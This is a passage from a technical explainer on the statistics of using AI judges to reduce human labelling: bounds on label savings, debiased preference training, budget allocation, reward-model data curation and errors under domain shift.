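Their main result is that when a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, $\rho^2$ is at most one half, so the judge can at most halve the number of human labels needed. This is because such a judge makes at least as many mistakes as the model, so at least half of the answers it marks wrong must be right.

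Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and the judge rejects all 10 wrong answers but also 10 correct ones. The judge's verdicts are 90% accurate, but half of its rejections are mistaken. The squared correlation between its verdicts and actual correctness is 0.44, so each human label combined with the judge's verdicts is worth at most 1.8 human labels used alone.

The bound of two rests on several assumptions:

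- Each output is either right or wrong, and the judge's verdict is also binary. Dorner and colleagues prove a similar bound for graded verdicts, but only for the correction method described above.
- The developer chooses which outputs to check at random.
- The method gives an unbiased estimate and doesn't model how the judge's errors depend on the prompt.
- The judge is right at least half the time, but no more often than the model it evaluates.

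The last condition makes sense when judging a task is about as hard as doing it. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model can reduce the number of human labels needed by up to a factor of four, so the bound is much less restrictive for work that is easy to check, such as integrals. The bound also doesn't automatically apply to comparisons between two models. In the win-rate example, people prefer model A's answers about 58% of the time, and the judge agrees with people on 70% or 88% of pairs. Both agreement rates are above A's win rate, which is why the savings can exceed a factor of two in the 88% case.

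In practice, the savings factor was usually below two even when the condition failed. With GPT-4 as the judge on MT-Bench, the ceiling stayed under two for all six models tested. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, it passed two only when leading models of 2024 judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. Letting Llama 3.1 405B give probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts raised the ceiling slightly above two for Llama 3 70B as well. The theorem depends on the judge's ability relative to the model it evaluates, so it applies to a new judge and a new model of similar ability as well as to these older ones.

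A judge's high agreement rate does not guarantee that fewer human labels are needed. Suppose a judge approves a random 90% of answers from a model that is right 90% of the time. The judge agrees with the truth 82% of the time, and its approval rate exactly matches the model's accuracy, but its verdicts contain no information about which answers are correct.

An accurate judge can even reverse a ranking. Suppose a judge gets 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions right. Model A gets the same 80 right plus 5 more, and model B gets the same 80 plus 15 more. Two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question always match, so A agrees with the judge on 95 questions and B on only 85. Scoring the models against the judge's answers therefore ranks A above B, even though B is more accurate.

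Dorner and colleagues' theorems are about measuring a model, not training one, but they raise the question of whether Xia and colleagues would have done as well by training only on the checked labels, which neither of their baselines did. With 40% of balanced labels flipped at random, the correlation with the correct labels is 0.2, so the ceiling on $\tau$ is 1.04, and the noisy labels would add almost nothing to an estimate of a simple average.

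Training differs because the AI-labelled pairs also give the policy more prompts and responses to learn from. But the debiased loss also gives human labels more weight than naive mixing does. With a fifth of the pairs checked, each human label counts about five times as much as an AI label. Some or most of the improvement might come from that extra weight, and running DPO on the checked fifth alone would test this.

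Another of the paper's experiments points the same way. Debiased identity preference optimisation, a second method, corrects an estimate of how often the policy beats the reference model and doesn't assume the Bradley-Terry formula. On summaries it raised the win rate from 66.2% with mixed labels to 71.7%. Giving the human labels additional weight raised it further to 77.6%, compared with 85.3% when all labels were correct. (A small AI model again stood in for people.)

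### Spending an annotation budget

Choosing which pairs to check, rather than checking at random, can reduce the number of human labels needed. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) considers a developer who wants to know whether a new version of a model is worse than the old one. The developer needs labels only where the two versions' outputs disagree, because the rest can't change the comparison. If the versions agree on 95% of inputs, only the other 5% need labels.

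An AI judge can then suggest which disagreements look most suspicious. A biased judge may waste some of the budget, but the final guarantee still holds as long as every disagreement has some minimum chance of being checked and the choice to check it is made before anyone sees the label.

Developers may also have to choose between a few expensive labels and many cheap ones. *Labels or Preferences?* (Dong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studies a case in which two AI models each propose a label, such as a risk rating for a social media post. A person can either investigate the post and give the true rating, or check it quickly and say which proposed rating is closer. The preference is therefore between two proposed labels, not two responses to a prompt.

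If the quick check costs 1 and the investigation costs $c$, the budget $B$ limits the numbers of each:

$$c\,n_{\mathrm{true}} + n_{\mathrm{quick}} \le B.$$

With a budget of 1,000, a developer could buy 200 true ratings at 5 each, 1,000 quick checks at 1 each, or 100 true ratings and 500 quick checks. Dong and colleagues prove that a meaningful share of the budget must go to true ratings, or the estimate won't approach the right answer however much data there is. If the proposals are 4 and 5 and the truth is 2, a quick check shows that 4 is closer but not that both are too high. Whether quick checks are also worth buying depends on how much information each adds for its price.

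Their method uses a small initial set of true ratings to estimate where each kind of label would help most. It then assigns each item probabilities of getting a true rating, a quick check or neither. They used it to estimate how cautious wording relates to politeness in a dataset of online requests, and report much better precision than with simpler strategies. But they derived the quick checks from existing human ratings, so every check was correct. Real checks would contain errors, so they would be less valuable than this test suggests.

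For reward models, the quality of labels can matter more than whether a person or a model supplied them. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) built a dataset of 40 million preference pairs and kept 26 million. People first checked a small set carefully. AI annotators then labelled further pairs, using similar human-checked pairs as examples, and the researchers looked for more pairs like those the current reward model got wrong. After eight rounds and about a million pairs, the process continued without people and relied on agreement between reward models and AI annotators.

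Their 8-billion-parameter reward model averaged 85.8 across seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model they tested, which had 70 billion parameters. They also tested parts of the process separately during the first round. Filtering new pairs with AI annotators alone improved the average score by only 0.1 points, while human filtering improved it by 2.3. Showing the AI annotators similar human-checked pairs added 0.9 points over AI annotation without those examples.

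A second test compared three ways of working with human annotators:

| What annotators had | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| No new labels | 71.0 | – |
| The conversation and two responses | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Also AI-written guidelines for each pair | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| Also search engines, AI assistants and a strict protocol | 74.2 | 3.2 |

Unaided human judgement brought a gain of only 0.4 points, which could be chance, since the three groups of pairs had differed by up to 0.6 points before this test. The large gain came from people who could look up facts and have an AI assistant run code, but made the final decision themselves. A developer who pays for a few hundred labels to correct an AI judge should therefore probably pay for careful ones, because hurried labels would add their own errors to the correction.

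Liu and colleagues say that fully automatic curation gave unsatisfactory results. They had not tried it at scale with the strongest reasoning models of the time, and today's models are much better, so an AI-only process might now gain more than the 0.1 points they reported.

### Labels from another domain

For a new domain, the most important assumption is that the human-labelled and AI-labelled prompts come from the same distribution. Xia and colleagues' weight corrects for differences in the *responses* to a prompt, but not for differences in the prompts themselves. The proof that the judge's bias cancels also depends on this assumption. If the human-labelled pairs come from a different distribution, the method subtracts the judge's bias on that distribution instead.

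Suppose the 200 checked pairs in the win-rate example came from an engineering forum, while the 10,000 AI-labelled pairs came from a cooking forum. On engineering questions, the judge overstates A's win rate by 10 points, perhaps because A writes longer answers. On cooking questions, it puts A's win rate at 70% when the true figure is 75%. The correction would subtract 10 points, giving 60% and raising the error from 5 points to 15. The reported standard error would still be 3.8 points, because it measures only random variation within each set.

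The same mistake would affect debiased DPO. The engineering labels would push the policy away from A's style, while cooks would want more of it. Adding more engineering labels would make the correction more precise but would not reduce this error.

In principle, a developer could also reweight the prompts, multiplying each checked pair's weight by

$$\frac{p_{\mathrm{target}}(x)}{p_{\mathrm{source}}(x)}.$$

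If baking questions make up 10% of the checked prompts and 30% of the target prompts, each checked baking question would count three times. This weighting can work when the two sets of prompts overlap. It can't make engineering questions represent cooking questions, because questions about roasting a turkey have practically no chance of appearing on the engineering forum. Xia and colleagues' theory has a similar requirement for responses, since it assumes that the weights stay within limits.

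Methods that avoid human labels have a similar restriction. Feuer and colleagues state that their guarantee about a judge's measured sensitivity covers only the batch of judgements tested, not new ones.

A developer could detect the problem with a small number of human labels from the target domain. If the judge and people disagree on 30% of cooking pairs, comparing their choices on 100 cooking pairs would measure the judge's bias there with a standard error of about 5 points. That is usually enough to distinguish a judge that understates A's win rate by 5 points from one that overstates it by 10. The developer could also use these labels to correct the bias on cooking, which 10,000 more engineering labels would not make possible.
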